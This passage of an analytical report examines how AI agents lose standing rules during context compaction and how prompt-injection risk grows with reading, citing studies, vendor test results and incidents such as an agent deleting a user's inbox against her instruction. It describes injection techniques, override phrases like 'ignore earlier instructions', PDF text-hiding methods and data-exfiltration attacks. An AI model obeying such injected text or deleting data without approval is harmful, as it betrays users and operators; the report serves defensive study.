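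It is also unclear whether token count is the right measure. In Gamage's data, failures tracked the number of tokens rather than the number of turns. However, two models were also tested with neutral padding about as long as the complex tool descriptions, as a control for length. The padding accounted for 38% of the effect of adding the descriptions in one model and none of it in the other.

Asking an agent to repeat its rules is a poor way to check whether it still follows them. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) defines a "knows-but-violates" rate for cases where a model breaks constraints it can restate accurately.

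### How compaction loses a rule

Compaction typically works as follows, although the details vary between products.

1. The agent's software counts the tokens in the session and starts compaction near the window's limit, usually at 90% to 95%, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
2. Some software first replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder. If the agent read its rules from a file, they can vanish here.
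3. The software asks a model to summarise the work so far. The summary may omit a rule, or describe the task in a way that contradicts it.
4. The software opens a fresh context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue, sometimes with the latest messages. A rule in the system prompt survives. A rule in an old user message survives only if the summary includes it.
5. At the next compaction, the model summarises a history that begins with the previous summary. A rule that is already missing stays missing unless someone restates it.

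Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, delivered the same rules through different channels to measure how much a rule's location matters. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in a preserved system message. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

### The OpenClaw incident

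On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted her inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". In the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) reported that the workflow had run well for weeks in a test inbox, but that the agent lost this instruction in the real one. In a post quoted by Willison, Yue said the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, which dropped the instruction.

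The explanation rests on Yue's own account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and that she told another user she might have missed one. The lost instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she sent three new messages within three minutes telling it to stop. A permission setting that blocked deletion would have protected the inbox whatever the cause.

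Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation using gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Their agent reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction until its context passed 100,000 tokens and compaction began. A scripted message such as "continue" then prompted it to resume but did not authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted email without approval afterwards.

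The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions and dropped it in the other 75. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 with it (8%). This is better evidence than the before-and-after comparison, because the "continue" message came only after compaction and might have caused some deletions by itself.

Chen used a cleaner control, giving agents the same forbidden request with and without compaction. Across seven models and nine rules, the agents never broke a rule while the full history was visible, but did so 30% of the time after one compaction. In the five models where Chen had another model judge the summaries, the violation rate was 0% when the rule survived and 38% when it did not, though this comparison also includes sessions in which an attacker tried to get the rule removed. Compaction increased violations of ordinary company policies, such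 as a spending limit, about eight times as much as violations of rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as leaking secrets.

The model that writes the summary can affect compliance more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke company policies 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% of the time when working from DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so longer ones would probably lead to fewer violations.

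### How many rules survive

Estimates of how many rules survive summarization vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules into 100,000-token histories and found that the summaries kept 17% of them on average. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions with human users and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' constraints.

The studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues used mostly small open models, stated each rule once at the top, and built many of the histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics. Salle and colleagues' constraints included descriptions of what to build, which a summary must keep for the work to continue. The summaries dropped only 6% of these descriptions, but they dropped 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone, which are the two kinds relevant to safety.

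Salle and colleagues also tested leading models from early 2026 on a task with three rules against cheating. The summary prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist, but on average, summaries from GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules, those from GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those from Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Compacting more often made no measurable difference to the task scores of the two models with million-token windows, so a developer who looked only at scores would miss the problem. The lost rules did not explain the cheating in this experiment, because it began before the first compaction.

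On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. About 36% of the rules survived ten compactions, whereas fewer than 3% would have if each compaction had independently kept 69% of the remaining rules, as the first one did. Compounding the first loss rate gives far too pessimistic a forecast because some rules seem to be much safer than others, and some models much better at keeping them.

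A larger window reduces the number of compactions. An agent that takes in 14 million tokens and compacts at 90% of its window will compact about 15 times with a million-token window and nearly 80 times with a 200,000-token one. But with a larger window, each summary has to cover more text. Wang and colleagues found that on one set of agent histories, summaries kept up to about 90% of rules at 10,000 tokens and fewer as the history grew to 100,000, while the summaries stayed about the same length. Whether larger windows protect rules overall depends on which effect is stronger. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so their results don't show which one is.

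### Repeating the rule

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule at intervals. If the software inserts a reminder of *r* tokens every *t* tokens, Rivasseau shows that the instructions' share of the context becomes

s/l + r/t

With regular reminders, the system prompt's share of the context still shrinks towards zero as the context grows, but the reminders' share stays constant. A 100-token reminder every 10,000 tokens keeps the combined share at 1% or more. In a million-token context with a 2,000-token system prompt, the combined share is 1.2%, six times the prompt's share alone.

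The reminders use 10,000 tokens, or 1% of the window. They would add roughly 22 cents to the earlier example of a 200-step session with $22 of input. The share preserved always equals the share of the window that reminders fill, so restoring the 25% that the prompt had at 8,000 tokens would take about a quarter of the context.

Rivasseau claims that repeating a reminder every *t* tokens guarantees it a minimum proportion of the model's attention, but this does not follow when attention is uneven. A better argument for reminders is that the latest one is never more than *t* tokens away. Reminders may also help rules survive compaction, since Wang and colleagues found that most of the summarising models they tested kept rules more often when the rules appeared late in the history or several times.

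Anthropic tested a "long conversation reminder" in Claude in September and October 2025, and users complained that it kept pulling the chatbot back to its standard personality. Nobody measured compliance, so the complaints are at best weak evidence that the method works, though Rivasseau takes them as a sign that it does.

Robinette and colleagues did measure it. They repeated the rule, using about 30 tokens, whenever the model broke it. They also tried replacing the conversation with a summary followed by the rule, and changing the attention mechanism itself. The last method calculates attention to the instructions separately from attention to everything else, then gives the instructions a fixed 60% of the combined result. This guarantees the instructions' share, which reminders can't do, but it requires access to the model's internals. The table shows compliance in 50-turn conversations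 after one inserted violation.

| Method | Gemma2 27B: style rules | Gemma2 27B: security and alignment rules | Gemma 7B: style rules | Gemma 7B: security and alignment rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 58% | 47% | 67% |
| Repeat the rule after a slip | 88% | 67% | 60% | 62% |
| Summarise, then state the rule | 92% | 69% | 41% | 75% |
| Fixed attention to instructions | 86% | 76% | 8% | 65% |

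Reminders restored the larger model's formatting but helped much less with its security and alignment rules, and the smaller model followed those rules slightly less often with reminders than without. Many of these rules ban a particular word, which a reminder repeats. The larger model did well with summaries, which suggests that compaction need not weaken a rule if the software restates it afterwards.

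These are old, small models and short conversations. Gamage recommends repeating rules every 7 to 10 turns for two newer models but doesn't report testing this. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, restating the rule immediately after compaction reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. The summary remained in the context, and in at least one session it had recast a request for suggestions as a task to delete email.

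### Pinning rules outside the summary

Pinning means the software stores the rules separately and inserts them word for word after every compaction, so they aren't lost. In Chen's tests, it brought violations back to 0% in all seven models and took about 47 tokens. The agents also completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the policy was in the full history, so pinning did not make them overcautious.

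Rules have to be identified before they can be pinned. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and copy any lasting constraint to a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules. With the list added to the summary, another model chose the compliant answer to a two-option question 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing. Processing 100,000 tokens of history took at most 13 seconds. The method reads only user messages, so it would miss a policy that the agent found in a file. Chen notes that pinning also requires a quotable rule, and that a fake operator notice can still cause some models to ignore a pinned rule.

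Pinning does not stop a rule from fading between compactions. The 47 pinned tokens make up about 0.5% of a 10,000-token context just after compaction, but only 0.005% once a million-token window fills up again. An agent with a very large window may need both pinning and reminders. Chen tested pinning on histories of a few thousand tokens, so this combination is untested at the lengths where it would matter most.

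### Training on long sessions

Training could in principle address both failures by teaching a model to follow distant rules and to keep them in its summaries. Rivasseau doubts that training can keep up, because the number of examples needed to cover every possible misuse grows exponentially with context length. This objection is not decisive, because models can generalise to situations they did not see in training. Gemma 4 31B's near-perfect record in Gamage's tests also suggests that fading is not inevitable, at least up to about 35,000 tokens.

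Some developers already train models on compaction. Salle and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has its Composer model summarise its own work during reinforcement learning. They do not measure how this training affects whether rules are kept. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 differ greatly in what they keep, but Salle and colleagues could not determine whether this was due to training on long contexts or to better summarising in general.

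The effect of such training probably depends on what it rewards. If developers reward only finished tasks, training does little to reinforce rules that aren't needed to finish them. To train a model to keep such rules, developers would have to check after compaction whether it still follows its initial instructions, and penalise it when it does not.

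## Injection density: more untrusted text, more hostile instructions

An agent can lose a standing instruction without anyone trying to remove it, and it can also pick up a new one through prompt injection. Refusal training offers little protection against injection because the planted command, such as forwarding a message or recommending a product, may be ordinary in other circumstances.

Injection density is the number of hostile instructions per unit of untrusted text. Even at a constant density, a model encounters more hostile instructions as it reads more untrusted text, and the increase is easy to calculate.

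### How exposure grows with reading

Suppose that a share *q* of the items an agent reads carries an injection, and that the items are independent of each other. One item is clean with probability 1 − q, so *m* items are all clean with probability (1 − q)^m. The chance of meeting at least one injection is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^m

An injection does no damage unless the model obeys it. If each one succeeds with probability *s*, a single item compromises the agent with probability qs, and the chance of at least one compromise is

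1 − (1 − qs)^m

When this chance is small, it is approximately m × q × s, so doubling the number of items read roughly doubles the risk. The chance reaches 63% after about 1/(qs) items.

Suppose one page in 10,000 carries an injection and each page is 2,000 tokens long. An agent that reads 16 pages, about as much as the GPT-4 version with the largest context window could hold in June 2023, has a 0.16% chance of reading at least one injection. At 500 pages, which fill a million-token window, the chance is 4.9%. At 7,000 pages, or 14 million tokens, it is 50%.

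### What people have planted on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made one of the first large measurements of *q* in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. That portion contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). The search found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, handling near-identical ones in groups, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

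That is about 8 pages per million, a twelfth of the density in the illustration. The true density is probably higher, because a phrase search misses disguised injections, injections hidden in images, and most injections in other languages. The archive also contains little material from behind logins, and it can miss injections that sites show only to AI agents.

To study the injections' aims, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from two services that scan internet-connected machines. The shares in this table, calculated from the researchers' counts, add up to more than 100% because some injections have more than one aim.

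| Aim | Share of 15,387 injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work | 58% | Return random numbers |
| Protect data | 27% | Do not reuse this profile or train on this text |
| Expose AI visitors | 20% | Include a given word in the reply |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 17% | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 10% | Give only a positive review |
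| Steal data | 0.1% | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Much of this is a dispute between publishers and the companies that scrape their sites. Site operators had planted 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. If a research agent obeyed one, the usual result would be a ruined summary. Only ten pages in the whole collection tried to steal data. Even if all ten came from the crawl, they would make up one in 120 million of its pages.

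Injection density may be rising. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the density would triple in a year and reach one page in 10,000 in a little over two years. Three months is a very short record for projecting that far ahead, as the history of window sizes shows.

### How often models obeyed

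Khodayari and colleagues then measured *s*. They picked 100 different injections at random, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for 5,200 runs, and the researchers inspected every answer.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed the injection | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
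| Snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, including hidden elements and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including technical headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

About 87% of the injections in the full collection were invisible to human visitors. HTML contains signs that a passage is hidden, such as a tiny font size, which a model can treat as suspicious. Converting the page to plain text removes these signs, so the injection looks like any other sentence.

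The low figures for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading. Khodayari and colleagues warn that some models ran out of context on these much longer inputs and failed before producing a usable answer. Excluding the failed runs raises the rate to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below the rate for plain text, so failures do not explain the whole difference. They may explain more of it than this correction suggests, though, because the small models most likely to obey the injected instructions were also the most likely to fail.

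This protection is accidental, as it was for Grok 4 Fast in the padding experiments. A larger window removes it because a model that can fit the whole page will finish reading it.

Small models followed the injected instructions 4.2% of the time across all four forms, and 8% of the time in plain text. Closed-source models such as GPT followed them 0.6% of the time and flagged the injection in a quarter of their answers. In six cases, however, a model flagged the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in the output does not show that the model resisted.

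With the measured density and the plain-text rate of 3.9%, the formulas give these results:

| Pages read | Tokens | Chance of meeting an injection | Chance of obeying one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,000 | 0.01% | 0.0005% |
| 500 | 1 million | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 7,000 | 14 million | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 500,000 | 1 billion | 98% | 15% |

The risk from ordinary web pages is tiny for one user with one full context window, but if a provider's agents ran a million such sessions a day, about 160 of them would obey an injection. A job that spreads a billion tokens over a thousand subagents would almost certainly encounter at least one injection.

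The two measured values do not match perfectly because about 45% of the injections in the crawl were in response headers, which an agent that reads plain text never receives. Such an agent's exposure is therefore lower than the table suggests. If the test sample included pages with header injections, the 3.9% also understates how often models obey the injections that reach them.

### Attack rates for the leading models

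Most injections on the web are fixed strings that people copy from each other. A determined attacker will write a better one, and developers test their models against these stronger attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives results against GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down 18-fold from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol is much weaker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which covers OpenAI's October update, reports that attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time against GPT-6 Sol and 4.2% of the time against GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family.

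The figure for Luna is higher than the 2.94% that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gave for its predecessor in August. OpenAI may have changed the test between the two, so the newer model is not necessarily worse. TechRepublic also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat. Attacks hidden in material the agent was reading succeeded about 75 times as often, and longer contexts contain more of this material.

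These rates partly measure resistance to an attacker used in training. OpenAI used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6 and extended the approach for Astra. Results were worse in an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, which tried 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use software tools or operate a computer. OpenAI reports that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra, with safeguards on, and in 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally hard and the attempts were independent, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the rate against GPT-Red. If some scenarios were harder than others, the average rate on the first attempt must have been higher still.

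In Anthropic's February tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate depended heavily on what the agent was doing. Attackers did not succeed in 200 attempts against an agent limited to coding tools. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

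The evidence on Google's models comes from outside researchers. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an attack that rewrites an injection in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update. The attack then makes the injection subtler if a defence blocks it, or more commanding if the model ignores it. They report high attack success rates against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025, and current ones may be less vulnerable, given the gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

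| Model and setting | Single attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% (GPT-Red) | 27% within 15 (Gray Swan) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% (GPT-Red) | 8.5% within 15 (Gray Swan) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% (GPT-Red) | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.2% (GPT-Red) | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, with safeguards | | 57.1% within 200 |

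The tests used different attacks and tasks, so the table can't rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's.

### An inbox that is one-third hostile

The published test that comes closest to measuring injection density used "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September and that run on Astra. Each agent received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks that GPT-Red wrote to make the agent reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. OpenAI ran the test 100 times, with 16,600 attack emails in total, and recorded no successful attacks.

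When a test finds no successes in *n* independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 16,600 trials, that is 0.02%. But the emails in each run shared an agent and a history, so they were not independent. It is more cautious to treat each of the 100 runs as one trial, in which case the true success rate could be up to 3% per inbox.

The density in this test was also about 40,000 times that of the web. An agent that has just seen dozens of suspicious emails may become warier, and a real attacker would probably send one good email to an inbox full of genuine ones. OpenAI did test single emails. GPT-Red refined each one over many attempts against an agent that had not seen the earlier versions. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded.

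Human testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and how they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' instructions in response, and says the remaining known attacks need a lot of preparation and are hard to reproduce.

Another of OpenAI's tests produced a much higher rate for GPT-6 Sol. An agent working on a browsing task could find a message board where what appeared to be other agents urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-6 Sol did what the messages asked in 11% of the runs where it found the board, compared with 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Astra. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 11% should not be read as an estimate of everyday risk. The result still suggests that a model's *s* for one style of injection is a poor predictor of its *s* for another.

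### What the formula leaves out

Affected pages cluster on certain hosts, but the formula treats pages as independent draws. The 9,676 affected pages in the crawl belonged to 285 hosts, an average of 34 each. An agent that reads 500 pages usually takes many of them from the same sites. If its pages come from ten randomly chosen hosts, the chance that at least one host is affected is about 0.01%, compared with 0.4% for 500 independent pages. The average number of injections per session stays about the same, so the few sessions that contain injections tend to contain many of them.

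An agent's exposure also depends on which sites it visits. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular domains and the highest concentration among those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Job listings and shopping sites had elevated rates even among popular domains. This matters because screening applicants and comparing products are obvious uses for an agent.

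In a targeted attack, the attacker knows the victim's email address, so exposure is nearly certain however little the agent reads. Only *s* matters then, regardless of the average injection density of the web. Reading more text helps this attacker indirectly, because a user who lets an agent read a whole inbox gives every sender a way to reach it.

The formula can overstate the risk when injections succeed or fail together. Suppose that 1% of injection templates always work on a certain model and the rest never do. The average *s* is then 1%, so the formula predicts a 63% chance of compromise after 100 injections. But if all 100 use the same template, the actual chance is 1%. Real injections often share templates, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found.

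Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after eight tries, but the attackers needed up to 200, so some scenarios must have been far more resistant than others. Because of this correlation between attempts, the formula overstates the risk to a single session. The correlation is a serious problem for a provider, however, because an injection that works is likely to work on every copy of the model at once.

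The formula holds *s* constant as *m* grows, but *s* may change with input length. If *s* fell in proportion to 1/*m*, it would cancel the growth in *m*, and reading more would add no risk. Dilution could lower *s* because the injection becomes a smaller part of the input, but it could also raise *s* because the operator's rule against obeying untrusted text becomes a smaller part too. LongPIBench, a benchmark for injections in long documents, is directly relevant to how *s* changes with length.

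Another reason to expect *s* to rise is that injections stay in a larger window for longer. The model processes the history again at every step, so an injection from step 10 of a 200-step session is in the input for the next 190 steps. Each step is another chance for the model to follow the injection, although these chances are surely correlated. With a small window, the injection drops out sooner unless a summary preserves it.

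**Spread.** Cross reports that OpenAI's testers, working in simulated environments, found injections that made an agent copy them into its emails, files and chat messages. The density of injections then depends on how many earlier ones succeeded. If other agents read each compromised agent's copies *k* times in total, the injection keeps spreading when *k* × *s* is greater than one. *k* would have to reach about 480 at Astra's 0.21%, but only 35 at GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%. *k* rises as agents read more of each other's output.

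**Injected falsehoods.** Some attacks contain no instruction that a defence could recognise. Geng and colleagues point out that when the attacker's task matches the user's task, the injection becomes disinformation. If a user asks which product is best and a page falsely claims that its own product is, the model can follow only the user's instructions and still give the attacker's answer. Reading more sources may help, because accurate pages can outnumber the false one.

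### How much an agent can read before the risk reaches 1%

We can estimate a break point by solving the formula for the number of items. If the operator accepts a risk *r* per session, the agent can read about r/(qs) items before exceeding that risk. The table sets *r* at 1% and converts this limit to tokens, again at 2,000 per page.

| Success rate per injection | 8 pages per million (web crawl) | 1 page in 10,000 | 1 page in 1,000 |
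|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (13 models on plain text) | 64 million | 5.2 million | 520,000 |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol) | 87 million | 7 million | 700,000 |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 1.2 billion | 96 million | 9.6 million |

The table relies on all the simplifications above, and it applies success rates from skilled attacks to densities that mostly reflect crude ones. It is more useful for comparing changes than for its absolute values. An 18-fold drop in attack success, like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, lets an agent read 18 times as much text at the same risk. Going from one full window to a billion tokens spread over many subagents increases the amount of text a thousandfold, which would more than cancel that gain.

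Injection density is the least certain of the inputs and can change the fastest. Anyone can publish a page containing hostile instructions at any time, while the rate at which injections succeed against a model stays fixed until the developer updates the model. Density also depends on which sources the operator lets an agent read. Restricting the agent to well-maintained sources may improve security as much as a new model generation would, and connecting it to a public inbox may weaken security by a similar amount.

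### Secrets in the same window

An attacker's gain from a successful injection depends on what else the agent can see. The standard example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in mid-2025. Copilot draws on a company's emails and documents. According to Cross, an outsider's email could lead Copilot to send out confidential data without any employee clicking on anything. Copilot was allowed to read both the email and the data, but handling them together was dangerous because a model receives trusted and untrusted text as a single stream of tokens.

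If a window holds *u* untrusted passages and *k* secrets, an instruction in any passage might expose any secret, which makes u × k pairs. A 20,000-token window with nine untrusted documents and one private one contains nine pairs. A million-token window with the same mix has 450 untrusted documents and 50 private ones, or 22,500 pairs. The number of pairs grows 2,500-fold when the text grows 50-fold.

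The chance of a leak does not grow that quickly. It depends on whether at least one injection succeeds, so it rises roughly in line with *u*. The number of secrets affects how much the attacker can take once that happens. If a successful injection exposes everything in the window, the expected number of secrets lost is

u × q × s × k

and this is the quantity that grows with the product. A company that watches only how often its agents are compromised would underestimate the growth in its losses.

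An attacker also needs a way to get the data out, and legitimate connections can provide one. VentureBeat describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent product, in which private data left through a connection the agent's sandbox allowed. The attack worked on both a small Claude Haiku model and Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, when the security firm PromptArmor tested it.

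Information can cross between tasks even without an attacker. OpenAI gave its dots agents a series of related tasks in one lasting environment, and what the agent was allowed to do often changed between tasks. The flagged violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. They occurred in 8.6% of samples with seven tasks and 19.7% of samples with twelve. The rate rose 2.3-fold, while the number of pairs of tasks rose about threefold. This is only a rough check on the idea that risk follows the number of pairs, because the violations also included other things, such as edits to shared documents.

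The injection and the secret can arrive in different sessions. Cross notes that an injection can corrupt an agent's long-term memory, so a passage it read on Monday may affect how it handles a confidential file on Friday. Deleting the original page or email would not repair the memory.

Splitting the million-token job evenly among 50 windows that share nothing reduces the number of pairs from 22,500 to 450, or nine per window. Keeping all the private documents in windows with no untrusted text would reduce it to zero, and information-flow defences enforce this kind of separation. But splitting the job means the agent can no longer compare everything at once, which is usually the reason for using a large window.

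## Hidden content in long documents

The exposure formula assumes that an injection is as likely to succeed in a long document as in a short one. Length may raise that chance, because a long document has more places to hide text and because researchers have tuned and tested many defences on inputs of a few hundred words.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some scientists who are asked to review a manuscript before publication now have a chatbot do it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* reported that papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden text meant for those chatbots. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv, with the text in white or microscopic type. Ten contained a request for a favourable review, three an instruction to recommend acceptance, two both, and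 three an outline of strengths to praise and trivial flaws to mention. According to Smithsonian magazine, Nature also found 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries.

The true number is probably higher, because authors can delete the hidden text before posting a paper publicly. Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe, since a trap needs only a harmless marker and all 18 papers contained instructions that would benefit their authors.

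*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a trap that ICML, a machine learning conference, later set for reviewers. The organisers hid an instruction in every submission for a model to include two phrases picked at random from a list of 170,000. They caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers as a result. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Models at the start of 2026 would therefore usually obey hidden text in a full-length paper, at least when the instruction was harmless.

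Instructions to change the verdict had much more varied results. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, hid one in each of 898 papers and asked 12 models for reviews. Among papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, adding it raised the scores of 76% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only about 10% with GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. All the models reviewed the same collection of papers, so length can't explain such a large gap.

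### How text stays out of sight

A PDF file stores characters separately from their appearance. An attacker can hide an instruction from human readers by making the text white, shrinking it, placing it outside the page, putting it in the file's metadata or using invisible characters. Li and colleagues altered a font so that people saw an ordinary notice where software extracted an instruction. These methods all work on a single page. A long document also lets an attacker rely on length alone, because a visible sentence on page 900 is effectively hidden if nobody has the 50 hours it takes to read a million tokens.

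Many systems convert a PDF to plain text before any defence examines it, which removes the signs of hiding, as it does for web pages. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested detectors on 2,919 one-page PDFs, a third of which had hidden instructions. Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, caught only 25% of the injected files from their extracted text. A detector that also used features such as position, font and colour missed 2 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, but it had an advantage because it was trained on files from the same generator. When its training excluded attacks that spell out an instruction as an acrostic, it ranked injected files above their harmless twins less often than chance.

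Prompt Guard's failure on single pages is a warning against blaming length for every injection that a detector misses in a long file.

Lin proposes comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text it recognises in an image of the page. This check can run page by page, so there is no obvious reason for it to become less accurate as documents grow. Reviewers for another conference, NeurIPS, discovered a similar method by accident. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one of them found the organisers' hidden instructions after converting PDFs to Word files.

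The comparison can't catch a visible instruction buried in a large amount of text, or manipulation that involves no instruction. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with manipulation of the second kind, in which a paper's presentation was repeatedly rewritten using an AI reviewer's feedback while its evidence stayed the same. The attack succeeded 75% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.2 points out of ten.

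### Defences that worked on short inputs

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), published in August, is the most direct test of injection defences on long documents. It covers four tasks: reviewing a paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and both summarising an email thread and drafting a reply. Each task has 100 documents written by GPT-5, plus real ones such as rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron. The documents run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. An attack on paper review succeeds if the model gives the paper 8 or 9 out of 9, and an attack on an email summary succeeds if the summary includes the attacker's link.

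The main experiments used six small open models plus GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The most effective of the hand-written attacks falsely claimed to come from someone in authority, such as the conference's organisers. Against GPT-4.1, a plain instruction never got the link into an email summary, but the false claim of authority did so 68% of the time. The documents were equally long, so the difference came from the wording.

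Liu and colleagues then added defences to one model, Llama-3.1-8B. MetaSecAlign 8B is that model with extra training to ignore instructions in untrusted text. PromptLocate tries to find and delete the injected passage. The table gives attack success rates on three older benchmarks with short inputs and on the synthetic long documents.

| Test | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
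| Three short benchmarks | 28–67% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Paper review | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| Email summary | 97% | 45% | 40% |
| Code review | 94% | 47% | 71% |

Four other defences barely helped on the long documents, where attacks still succeeded 91% to 98% of the time on average. These defences included warning the model, marking off the untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it. On real résumés, the attack succeeded every time against MetaSecAlign 8B, compared with 42% of the time against the ordinary model with no defence.

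The table's rates for email and code review without a defence are higher than the 70% and 87% the paper gives elsewhere for the same model and attack. With 100 documents per task, chance alone can also shift a rate by up to about 10 percentage points. The collapse of MetaSecAlign 8B on paper review is far too large to be explained by either this inconsistency or chance.

An injection's position also mattered. In code review, moving it from the first line to the last raised the success rate against undefended Llama-3.1-8B from 53% to 87%. The increase was smaller for email and paper review, and résumé screening was already at 100%. Li and colleagues found the same tendency with Gemini 3 Flash, which raised the scores of 91% of low-scoring papers when the instruction came at the end. Chroma had found that position made little difference to whether models could find a buried sentence, but models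 may be more likely to follow an instruction near the end because it comes just before they answer.

### What this means for leading models

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and Liu and colleagues caution that their results might not apply even to the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The results are therefore poor evidence of how well the defences built into leading models work in long contexts.

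The benchmark includes one result for a more recent leading model, GPT-5.6. With no added defence, the authority attack succeeded 61% of the time, averaged over the four tasks. Without an attack, the model gave the answer the attacker wanted 8% of the time. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect injections had succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time.

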